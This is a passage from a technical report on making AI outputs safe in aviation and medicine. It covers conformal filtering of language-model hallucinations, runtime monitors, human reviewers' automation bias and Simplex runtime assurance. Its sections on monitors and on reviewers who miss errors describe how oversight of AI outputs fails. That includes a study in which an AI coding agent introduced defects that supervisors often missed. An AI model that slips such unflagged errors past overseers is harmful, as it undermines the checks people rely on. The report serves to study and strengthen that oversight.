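Bai and Jin tried this on machine-written chest X-ray reports, using 100 reports for calibration and 200 for testing. The loss was a weighted count of the findings on which a report disagreed with the expert's version. Over 100 repetitions, both average rates stayed close to their targets.

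### How ranking produces a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, is based on a fact about ranks. Each of *n* calibration cases has a known number attached, and a new case has an unknown one. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling all *n* + 1 of them would not change their joint distribution, the new number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. It is therefore no larger than the *k*th smallest calibration number with probability *k*/(*n* + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. The argument works for any network that treats the calibration cases and the new case alike.

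In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied this argument to text. Their program splits an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold determined by the calibration set.

An airline could calibrate its maintenance assistant on 99 past questions. Engineers check every claim in the 99 answers against the manual. For each answer, a program then finds the lowest threshold at which the manual supports every remaining claim. One of the answers might look like this:

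| Claim | Score | Does the manual support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the connector for corrosion | 0.93 | Yes |
| Measure the sensor's supply voltage | 0.81 | Yes |
| Replace the pressure sensor | 0.64 | No |
| Reset the circuit breaker | 0.52 | Yes |

If the assistant keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this answer needs a threshold of 0.64, which also removes the correct claim about the circuit breaker. An answer with no unsupported claims needs a threshold of 0. If the highest-scoring claim in an answer is unsupported, the threshold has to remove the whole answer.

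The program sorts the 99 thresholds and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.78. The assistant then shows only claims that score above 0.78. Each new answer has its own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown because nobody has checked the answer. By the ranking argument, that threshold is at most 0.78 with a probability of at least 90%, and in those cases the filter removes every unsupported claim. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the filter would then delete far more correct text.

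The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true success rate for the chosen threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and it falls below 85% for about 6% of calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time and observed a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because they tested on only 25 others.

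### How much text the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on short biographies, questions typed into a search engine, and mathematics problems. They labelled 50 answers of each kind themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. Their best-performing scoring method counted how often a claim reappeared when the model answered the same question five more times.

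Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, used the same score on medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, then trained a weighted combination of four scores to retain more claims. They also lowered the guaranteed probability for each question until about 70% of the claims remained. For a question about shingles vaccination, requiring a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while requiring 63% kept almost all of it.

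| Experiment | Answers with no unsupported claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | About 80% (25% unfiltered) | About half |
| The same, search questions | About 90% (75% unfiltered) | About three quarters |
| The same, mathematics | About 90% (75% unfiltered) | About nine tenths |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical, repetition score | 90% | 24% |
| The same, combined score | 90% | 39% |
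| The same, adjustable guarantee | 50% to 85%, depending on the question | At least 70% for most answers |

These are old models, and a current model that makes fewer unsupported claims would lose less text. With an adjustable guarantee, the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, but an engineer could treat an answer with a 63% chance of being fully supported only as a lead to check.

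### The calibration-size floor

A better model does not reduce the minimum number of calibration cases. For a failure rate of *a*, the program needs the calibration value with rank (1 − *a*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, and that rank can't exceed *n*. This requires

*n* ≥ 1/*a* − 1.

Guaranteeing an error rate of one in ten takes at least 9 labelled cases, one in a thousand takes 999, and one in a billion takes 999,999,999. At one minute per case, an engineer would need about 1,900 years to label the last set. With fewer cases, the method can guarantee the rate only by setting a threshold that deletes everything.

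The minimum number of calibration cases is rarely enough in practice. With 999 cases and a target of one in a thousand, the program has to use the largest of the 999 values as its threshold. If an invented step in just one calibration answer received a nearly perfect score, almost every later answer would be left empty.

The floor is about a third of the 3,000 failure-free trials that an ordinary test needs to support the same rate, because calibration guarantees the rate only on average over calibration sets. An airline that wanted 95% confidence in the particular threshold it chose would also need about 3,000 cases. One advantage of calibration is that a failure among the calibration cases raises the threshold, whereas a failure in a test can invalidate the claim.

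Conformal risk control extends the method from yes-or-no failures to losses of different sizes, such as the share of an answer's unsupported claims that survive the filter. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never increase when the threshold rises. The program picks the lowest threshold for which

(total calibration loss + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. Even with zero total calibration loss, *n* must be at least 1/*a* − 1, so the minimum *n* is the same. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines this with selective prediction in a two-stage method that limits the loss among the cases the system accepts.

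### Averages that hide bad cases

Like other statistical guarantees, this one is an average over the whole mix of questions, so the success rate can be much lower for rare hydraulic faults than for common ones. Cherian and colleagues found similar variation in biographies of people sampled from Wikipedia, counting a biography as a failure if more than three false claims survived the filter. When they used the same threshold for everybody, the failure rate depended on how many readers a person's Wikipedia page had.

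No method can guarantee 90% for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data or uselessly cautious outputs, but a guarantee for each group on a fixed list is possible. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, but then each group needs the minimum number of labelled answers. For 20 aircraft systems and a failure rate of one in a thousand, engineers would have to label at least 999 answers per system, or 19,980 in total. Cherian and colleagues instead fitted one rule that sets the threshold from features of the question. It kept the failure rate near its target for both famous and obscure people by retaining more claims about famous people than about obscure ones.

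*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that stronger group guarantees typically lead to more abstentions. It reports that scoring claims with several language models preserves substantially more of them than earlier conformal methods. All these methods require someone to define the groups in advance, and a fault on a newly delivered engine type may not belong to any of them.

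Errors in the labels also carry over into the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds for any judge of whether an answer is supported, including an automatic one, so strictly it limits how often that judge would reject an answer. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calls its judge an "oracle" but allows it to be a trained network. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo label the medical claims, in some cases against reference answers that a language model had written. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of filtered answers, a 90% guarantee becomes 88%, which may be tolerable. The 99.9% guarantee the airline asked for would become 97.9%, which allows 21 times as many failures.

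### Empty answers and missing steps

If the filter removes every claim from an answer, the empty answer contains no unsupported claim and counts as a success. Suppose the filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 40 still contain an invented step. Then 90 answers count as successes and the 90% guarantee holds, although a quarter of the answers that engineers see are faulty. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers and the success rate among them. It also measures whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question, since a filter can only delete text.

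Deleting a step from a repair procedure can itself be dangerous. Suppose the manual's procedure is to release the hydraulic pressure and then disconnect a hose. If the pressure step scores low and the hose step scores high, the filter keeps only the instruction to disconnect the hose. The manual supports that instruction, but following it alone could injure someone. Mohri and Hashimoto's method scores each claim separately. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends it to reasoning steps that depend on one another. For repair instructions, a simpler precaution is to show or withhold the whole procedure.

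### When operating conditions change

Exchangeability fails if the cases in deployment differ from those in the calibration set. Chen and colleagues tested this on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, always supplying the model with a suitable reference text. They calibrated the filter on GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

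They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the success rate fell sharply. The guarantee held again once the calibration set also contained a large enough share of false claims, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. The scores could not separate the planted claims from the true ones, so a safe threshold had to remove both.

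If only the mix of questions has changed, a program can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that have become more common. With the right weights, the guarantee holds again. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from numerical representations of the prompts, and reports that they can become highly unbalanced when the change is large. A few calibration cases then determine the threshold almost entirely. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also describes accurate weights as hard to learn when the old and new conditions differ greatly. Weighting cannot correct labels that have gone out of date, for instance when the manufacturer has revised the manual or the supplier has updated the model.

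Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured how this uncertainty affects the number of samples needed when a system must also answer a minimum share of questions. Their procedure either certifies both the error rate among answers and the share of questions answered, or issues no certificate. In one simulated setting with known weights, it issued a certificate in some runs with 4,096 samples and in all runs with 16,384. When the procedure had to estimate the weights, these figures rose to 524,288 and 1,048,576, though other differences between the two versions account for part of the increase. Halving the margin between the required performance and the limit of what the system can do also roughly quadruples the number of labelled samples needed.

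Across 1,024 simulated settings, the version with known weights issued certificates in 583 and the version with estimated weights in 8, and none of the certificates was false. Liu and colleagues then calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions, and tried to certify it for questions about news articles, but the procedure issued no certificate. Their later analysis suggested that the system could not answer the required share of questions while staying within the permitted error rate. If so, more data would not help.

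Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during operation. Let *a*ₜ be the failure rate the program aims for at step *t*, and let *e*ₜ be 1 if the output failed and 0 if it did not. The update is

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *g*(*a* − *e*ₜ),

where *g* is a small step size. A failure makes the next threshold stricter, and a success loosens it slightly. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, restate a known proof that after *T* steps the average failure rate is within (max(*a*, 1 − *a*) + *g*)/(*Tg*) of the target, however conditions change. For a target of 10%, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 decisions, that is within 0.9 percentage points. For a target of one in a thousand, the same calculation gives a margin of one percentage point, ten times the target itself.

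The update depends on finding out after each decision whether the output was wrong, which would mean checking every answer from the maintenance assistant, including any text it withheld. The proof also allows a run of failures after a sudden change, as long as later successes offset it. Because the rule loosens the threshold after successes, it pushes the system towards the target rate even when the system could do better. Opoku and Banahene tested whether giving more weight to similar past prompts would reduce failures after a change. All the online methods they compared reached their long-run target, and the weighting brought no consistent gain.

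### A guarantee for a single question

Conformal methods average over questions. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tries to limit the risk for each question separately. The program samples several answers to the same question, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After *n* samples, it computes a margin of error,

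*r*ₙ = √(ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/*d*)/(2*n*)),

where *d* is the permitted chance that the calculation misleads. If the observed failure rate plus *r*ₙ is within the risk budget, the program shows the next answer it generates. If the observed rate minus *r*ₙ exceeds the budget, it refuses. It also refuses if 40 samples don't settle the matter.

The experiment used the language model Llama 3.3 70B, a risk budget of 40% and *d* = 5%. The program answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, many of which had no knowable answer. The verifier found no errors in the answers shown. Two common methods, based on confidence and agreement between samples, also answered all the easy questions, with error rates of 31% and 28%.

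The sample counts that Mohandas reports do not fit the formula. With a budget of 40%, the program must draw at least 17 samples before it may answer, even if all of them are valid, but the reported average for the easy questions is 9.3. It must draw at least 7 before it may refuse, but the reported average for the hard questions is 6.1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the published procedure works as described.

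A 40% error budget is also far from any safety target. For a budget of one in a thousand, the formula requires about 3.4 million samples per question, largely because it uses a margin of error suited to rates near one half. A fixed run of about 3,000 valid samples would support the same rate with 95% confidence, but that is still too many to generate while an engineer waits. The result depends on the verifier, just as test results depend on automatic judges. An airline with a good verifier would want to use it to check the displayed answer, which this procedure does not require.

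### When declining to answer is unsafe

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly certifies the error rate among answers, the share of cases answered, and a measure of usefulness. Usefulness is the average of *Av* − *c*(1 − *A*), where *v* is the value of an answer, *c* is the loss from an abstention, and *A* is again 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention. Suppose the maintenance assistant saves ten minutes when it answers and wastes two when it abstains. It then saves time on average if it answers more than one question in six. During a landing approach, however, abstaining does more harm as the aircraft descends, so no single value of *c* is accurate throughout.

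The most dangerous way for the vision network to abstain is to report nothing. If an obstacle is present on one approach in 10,000, a detector that never reports anything is right on 99.99% of approaches, so it satisfies a 99.9% conformal guarantee while missing every obstacle. The airline must therefore calibrate separately on occupied and empty runways.

Conformal prediction in its original form suits this arrangement because it produces a set of possible answers. The set can contain "clear", "obstacle", both or neither, and in the last two cases the system reports "cannot tell". Calibration on occupied runways limits how often the set wrongly leaves out "obstacle", which would be a missed detection, and calibration on empty runways limits how often it leaves out "clear", which would be a phantom. To keep missed detections to one in a thousand, the airline needs at least 999 labelled approaches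 to occupied runways. Real recordings are scarce, and staged or simulated approaches may not be exchangeable with real ones.

These guarantees do not limit how often the system reports "cannot tell". If the crew must then abandon the landing, a 1% rate at an airport with 600 landings a day means six extra go-arounds a day. These would tend to cluster, because low sun or wet tarmac affects every arriving aircraft at once. Each crew would burn more fuel, rejoin busy airspace, and face the same conditions on the next approach. For an aircraft short of fuel or with a failed engine, another attempt may be riskier than landing. Once the aircraft is braking on the runway, going around may no longer be possible.

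Abstaining during an approach is therefore acceptable only if the crew has a safe alternative and time to use it. A requirement could set a height below which the system may not start reporting "cannot tell", and define what the crew does if the report comes earlier, such as continuing only if they can see for themselves that the runway is clear. It would also need to limit abstentions in the worst weather the approval covers, because a yearly average could hide an hour in which the system abstained on every approach.

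## Detecting unsupported outputs in use: automatic monitors and human reviewers

A system that can abstain will still sometimes show an unsupported output, whatever its threshold, so operators also want to catch such outputs as they appear. A runtime monitor watches inputs, internal signals or outputs during operation and raises an alarm. An engineer can do the same job by reading the assistant's answer critically before acting on it. Two rates describe either detector. The miss rate is the share of unsupported outputs it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of supported outputs it flags.

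### What the two error rates imply

Suppose the maintenance assistant produces 10,000 answers, 100 of which (1%) contain an unsupported step. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 90 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 supported answers. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. Of the 9,415 answers that pass, 10 are unsupported, or about 0.1%.

In general, if *h* is the hallucination rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of passed outputs that are unsupported is

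*hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)).

This is close to *hm* when *h* and *f* are small. To reduce a hallucination rate of 1% to one in 100,000, a monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.1%. When the assistant hallucinates less often, a smaller share of the alarms are real. If only one answer in 10,000 is unsupported, the same monitor still raises about 501 alarms per 10,000 answers, of which on average one in 556 is real.

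Researchers usually report a detector's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen supported output. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in the example needs an AUC of about 0.98. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 that flags 5% of supported answers catches only about a third of the hallucinations, and 0.7% of the answers it passes are unsupported.

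### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks the network's input, not its output. A common design takes the network's internal representation of an image, measures its distance from the representations of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. With the approach camera, it might flag a dirty lens or an unusual runway surface.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) examines this technique along with uncertainty estimates, deliberately manipulated inputs and feature collapse, and includes a use case from aviation. In feature collapse, a network gives nearly the same representation to very different inputs. The distance test then fails, because the representation of an unfamiliar baggage tractor can be close to those of empty runways.

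A monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar images would still raise false alarms and miss some hallucinations. The network may correctly report a new type of tractor, which would trigger an unnecessary alarm. It may also report a phantom truck on the kind of wet tarmac that appears throughout its training data, and the monitor would not flag that image. If half of all phantoms occur on ordinary images, the monitor will miss nearly all of those.

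Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, draw a parallel between this problem and hallucination in language models. They treat detection as a hypothesis test, which decides whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a default assumption, and borrow from methods for running several tests at once. Such methods matter because false alarms add up. Five tests that each wrongly flag 5% of supported answers could together flag up to 25%.

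### Disagreement among repeated answers

A language model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked again. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales) therefore asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of hallucination. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of such scores as the average similarity over all *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs of *K* sampled answers. A low average is flagged as a possible hallucination.

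Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "45 Nm" and "a torque of 45 newton metres" count as the same answer. If a share *p*ⱼ of the answers falls into group *j*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ.

Ten answers that split five, three and two across three torques have an entropy of 1.03, and the entropy falls to 0 if all ten give the same torque.

The method fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Suppose its training text contained many copies of a superseded manual that specified 45 newton metres, while the current manual specifies 54. If the model answers from memory, all ten samples may give 45. The entropy is then 0, as it is for a well-supported answer, and drawing a thousand samples wouldn't change that. If 30 of the 100 unsupported answers in the example are of this kind, the monitor can't reduce its miss rate below 30% without flagging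 every supported answer on which the samples agree. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, at least 0.32% of the passed answers would then be unsupported, three times the earlier share.

Disagreement between runs seems to be a weak sign of hallucination even when the model is given a source text. *PARALLAX* (2026) finds that a group of detectors that need extra runs of the model perform close to chance on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied texts in which people marked the hallucinations. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a passage tends to misread it the same way each time.

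Checking an output with a different model can help, since two models may not share the same false belief. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several leading models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also increase when systems are combined. If three monitors each wrongly flagged 5% of supported answers, independently of one another, together they would flag 14%.

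### Probes on internal signals

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes, and predicts whether the answer contains a hallucination. Developers train the probe on answers that people have labelled. They hope that the activations differ when the model lacks support for what it writes, even if the wording sounds confident. Running a probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations.

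Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested several probes and a more elaborate method called ReDeEP. On RAGTruth answers written by the small model Llama 2 7B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.80 and ReDeEP reached 0.73. But the model's hallucination rate varied widely across RAGTruth's three tasks: 86% when writing text from structured data, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. A rule that flags every structured-data answer and no others, without reading any of them, has an AUC of 0.71.

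Within the separate tasks, the simple probe's AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.69, and ReDeEP's to between 0.40 and 0.64. When Dubanowska and colleagues moved the detectors from RAGTruth to the reading questions in SQuAD, every detector scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. These models were small and fairly old, and activations in newer ones may carry a clearer signal. Even so, an airline could not assume that a probe trained on questions about one aircraft type would work on another.

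Hallucinations also have different causes, and a single signal may not detect them all. Zeng and colleagues attribute 89% of 3,499 errors on an instruction-following benchmark to faulty reasoning and 11% to wrong facts. Their HalluGuard score combines a measure of how well the model's internal representation suits the task with a measure of how strongly small disturbances grow as the answer gets longer. They report that it outperformed 11 other methods across ten benchmarks and nine models. Even high scores on every benchmark would not show that a threshold set on one works on another.

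### Comparing each claim with a source

The most direct monitor checks the answer against the definition of hallucination. It splits the answer into claims, finds the most relevant passage for each, and uses a classifier or a second language model to decide whether the passage supports the claim. An error the assistant makes consistently is no harder for this monitor to detect, because the current manual gives the figure as 54 however often the assistant repeats a different one. The monitor can fail by retrieving the wrong passage or misjudging the right one.

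CORA, an assistant that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, was right more often when at least one citation supported its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge the citations for each of 192 answers. By majority vote, at least one citation supported the answer in 80% of cases. CORA was right in 92.9% of those cases and in 65.8% of the rest.

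Based on these percentages, an alarm for answers with no supporting citation would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (a 46% miss rate) and wrongly flagged 25 of the 168 right ones (a 15% false-alarm rate). Of the answers it passed, 7% would still have been wrong, compared with 12.5% of all answers without the alarm. Some misses are unavoidable because a genuine source can support a wrong answer. A monitor that used software instead of three physicians would add its own misjudgements.

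Checking claims one at a time also cannot reveal missing information. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Similarly, an answer giving repair instructions might leave out the step of releasing hydraulic pressure. To catch this, the monitor must also check that every step of the manual's procedure appears in the answer.

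### Whether detection is possible in principle

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any algorithm could detect hallucination, even with unlimited time and computing power. They adapt a setting from Gold's 1960s work, in which an algorithm sees examples from one of a known list of candidate sets without being told which. Here that set is *K*, which contains all correct statements, and the algorithm may also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, it always judges correctly whether the model ever produces a statement outside *K*.

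They prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if another algorithm can identify *K* among the candidates from the same examples. Their proof converts each kind of algorithm into the other. Learning theorists have known for decades that identifying *K* in this way is impossible for most lists of candidates.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a manufacturer's valid part numbers are either all whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and a language model will produce any whole number. The algorithm sees only valid numbers. If it has seen everything up to 1,000 and concludes that the model does not hallucinate, the limit may be exactly 1,000. If it keeps answering that the model hallucinates, it is wrong should there be no limit. No rule for switching between the two verdicts works in every case. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the point with the multiples of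 an unknown number, but there detection is possible, because the smallest multiple shown eventually reveals the number. The slip does not affect their theorem.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable list of candidates if the algorithm is also given incorrect statements labelled as incorrect. It can then check whether the model would produce any of them, and a model that hallucinates will eventually match one.

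The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, however, and its proof assumes that every possible statement is eventually labelled correctly. Real training sets label only a small share of possible errors, which may be one reason probes trained on labelled errors still fail on new data. The theorem's verdict also applies to the model as a whole, not to each answer.

The negative result matters less for the maintenance assistant than its title suggests, because a monitor that has the current manual does not need to infer from examples which answers the manual supports. Karpowicz's result about checking answers against fixed evidence is therefore more relevant.

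Out-of-distribution detectors have a similar limit. Developers can measure the false-alarm rate on familiar images, but the miss rate depends on unfamiliar images that they don't have. Some new object could produce an image within any range the detector accepts, so training on familiar images alone can't guarantee a particular miss rate. A guarantee needs an assumption about how unfamiliar images will differ from familiar ones. Examples of unfamiliar images help, as labelled errors do for text, but if the same image can arise in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, every detector will sometimes be wrong.

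### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Human reviewers also miss errors. Most of the recent experiments that measured how often they do so were in medicine. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

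The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the others 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with mostly good advice, not how physicians would have done without AI advice.

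Other studies recorded what happened to individual wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, and the first ten were all correct. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to patients.

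In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had US radiologists diagnose cases from scans, most of them with advice from GPT-4. Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer and citations. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined records from Kenyan clinics where clinicians used an AI adviser with real patients.

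| Study | Reviewers | Wrong AI outputs | What the reviewers did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 | Gave a wrong rating in 55% to 80% of cases, depending on experience (18% to 20% when the AI was right) |
| Biro and colleagues, replies to patients | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | Sent 35% to 45% without any edit |
| Spitzer and colleagues, scans | 101 radiologists | 20% to 35%, depending on format | Gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 80% of cases, depending on format |
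| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 46 physicians | 92 of 736 | Gave up a right answer of their own in 17 of 48 cases |
| Agweyu and colleagues, primary care | Clinicians at 16 clinics | 115 harmful outputs in 1,469 records | Adopted 25 fully and 42 partly |

The figures are not strictly comparable, but none suggests a miss rate near 1%. Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics followed 58% of the harmful recommendations at least in part. That study has the advantage of covering real patients, although the evaluators had to judge from the records whether a clinician had followed the advice. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

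Reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to their performance. In the study of replies to patients, 75% of the physicians considered the AI drafts safe, even though 13 to 15 of the 20 dealt inadequately with the errors, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

### Over-reliance and rare errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. It reports that users of conventional automation in aviation and similar settings overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Pilots using the approach camera might look less carefully for vehicles when the detector flags none, or abandon a landing because of a false detection. The causes listed in the report include a preference for mental shortcuts and a belief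 that the system's judgement is better than one's own.

The way a system presents its advice also affects how often reviewers follow its errors. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. They did so in 25% to 31% of cases when they saw a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation.

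Citations can make over-reliance worse. In 48 cases in Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no citation supporting CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that a citation did support it. The numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the support themselves, those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

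If the effect is real, an airline can't multiply the miss rates of a monitor and an engineer to estimate how many unsupported answers get past both. With miss rates of 10% for the monitor and 58% for the engineer, that calculation gives about 6 of the 100 unsupported answers. But a monitor that compares claims with the manual lets through the answers that the manual seems to support, and an engineer is least likely to question those answers.

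Most of these experiments also made errors much more common than they would be in a mature system. In the controlled studies, between an eighth and a half of the AI outputs were wrong. In the earlier example, only about one in 940 answers that pass the monitor is unsupported. An engineer who reads 20 of these answers a day would see an unsupported one about every 47 working days, after hundreds of supported answers had given them reason to trust the system.

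Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some said they checked less once a system had proved reliable, and one became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. In a later experiment, 36 participants supervised an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that produced no such signal, while remaining highly confident. Many used generic checks that could not have revealed the defect. An invented repair step, likewise, usually gives no visible sign that it is wrong.

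Better displays do not necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It calls for a clear and workable human role that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the maintenance assistant, the claim that "the engineer will check the answer" would need evidence that the engineer has time to check, has the relevant manual page, and does find errors.

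### When human review helps

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, because it included a control group of radiologists who worked without AI. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group. The groups that saw a single diagnosis or a list of five did not differ clearly from the control group. Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step explanations and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis.

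Chanda and colleagues found a similar gain, from 70.8% to 82.6%. Such results show that AI helps physicians, but an assurance argument depends on whether physicians catch the AI's mistakes. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more often than the physicians it assisted. They replaced 31 of its 92 wrong answers with right ones, but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right. As a detector of CORA's errors, this panel had a miss rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

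*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises similar results from randomised trials in 2025 and 2026, in which physicians who used AI did better than those who used conventional resources but did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Review is more likely to help when the reviewer has information the system lacks, for example when an engineer can inspect the actual component.

Monitors can also direct the reviewer's attention. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were also told ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and shown a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others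 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light was often justified. With the monitor and 1% hallucination rate from the earlier example, 85% of red lights would be false alarms, and engineers might learn to ignore them.

An airline could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known errors among the assistant's answers and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. By the zero-failure formula, a reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 planted errors has a miss rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Engineers would also see faulty answers more often, which might keep them more alert. The measured rate would apply only to the kinds of error the airline planted.

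## Independent checks that stop an unsupported output from causing harm

Monitors and human reviewers miss some unsupported outputs, so engineers can also limit what a wrong output can do. They place a small program between the network and the aircraft to check every command against safety limits. If the program rejects a command, other controls take over. The applicant then certifies the program and those controls, and needs to claim much less about the network.

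### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command. A checker tests whether the command would keep the aircraft inside a safety envelope, the set of states from which it can still avoid harm. If so, the command passes through unchanged; otherwise, a switch gives control to a simple, verified fallback controller. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues quote Lui Sha's description of the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues.

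The safety envelope excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but an accident can no longer be avoided. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time.

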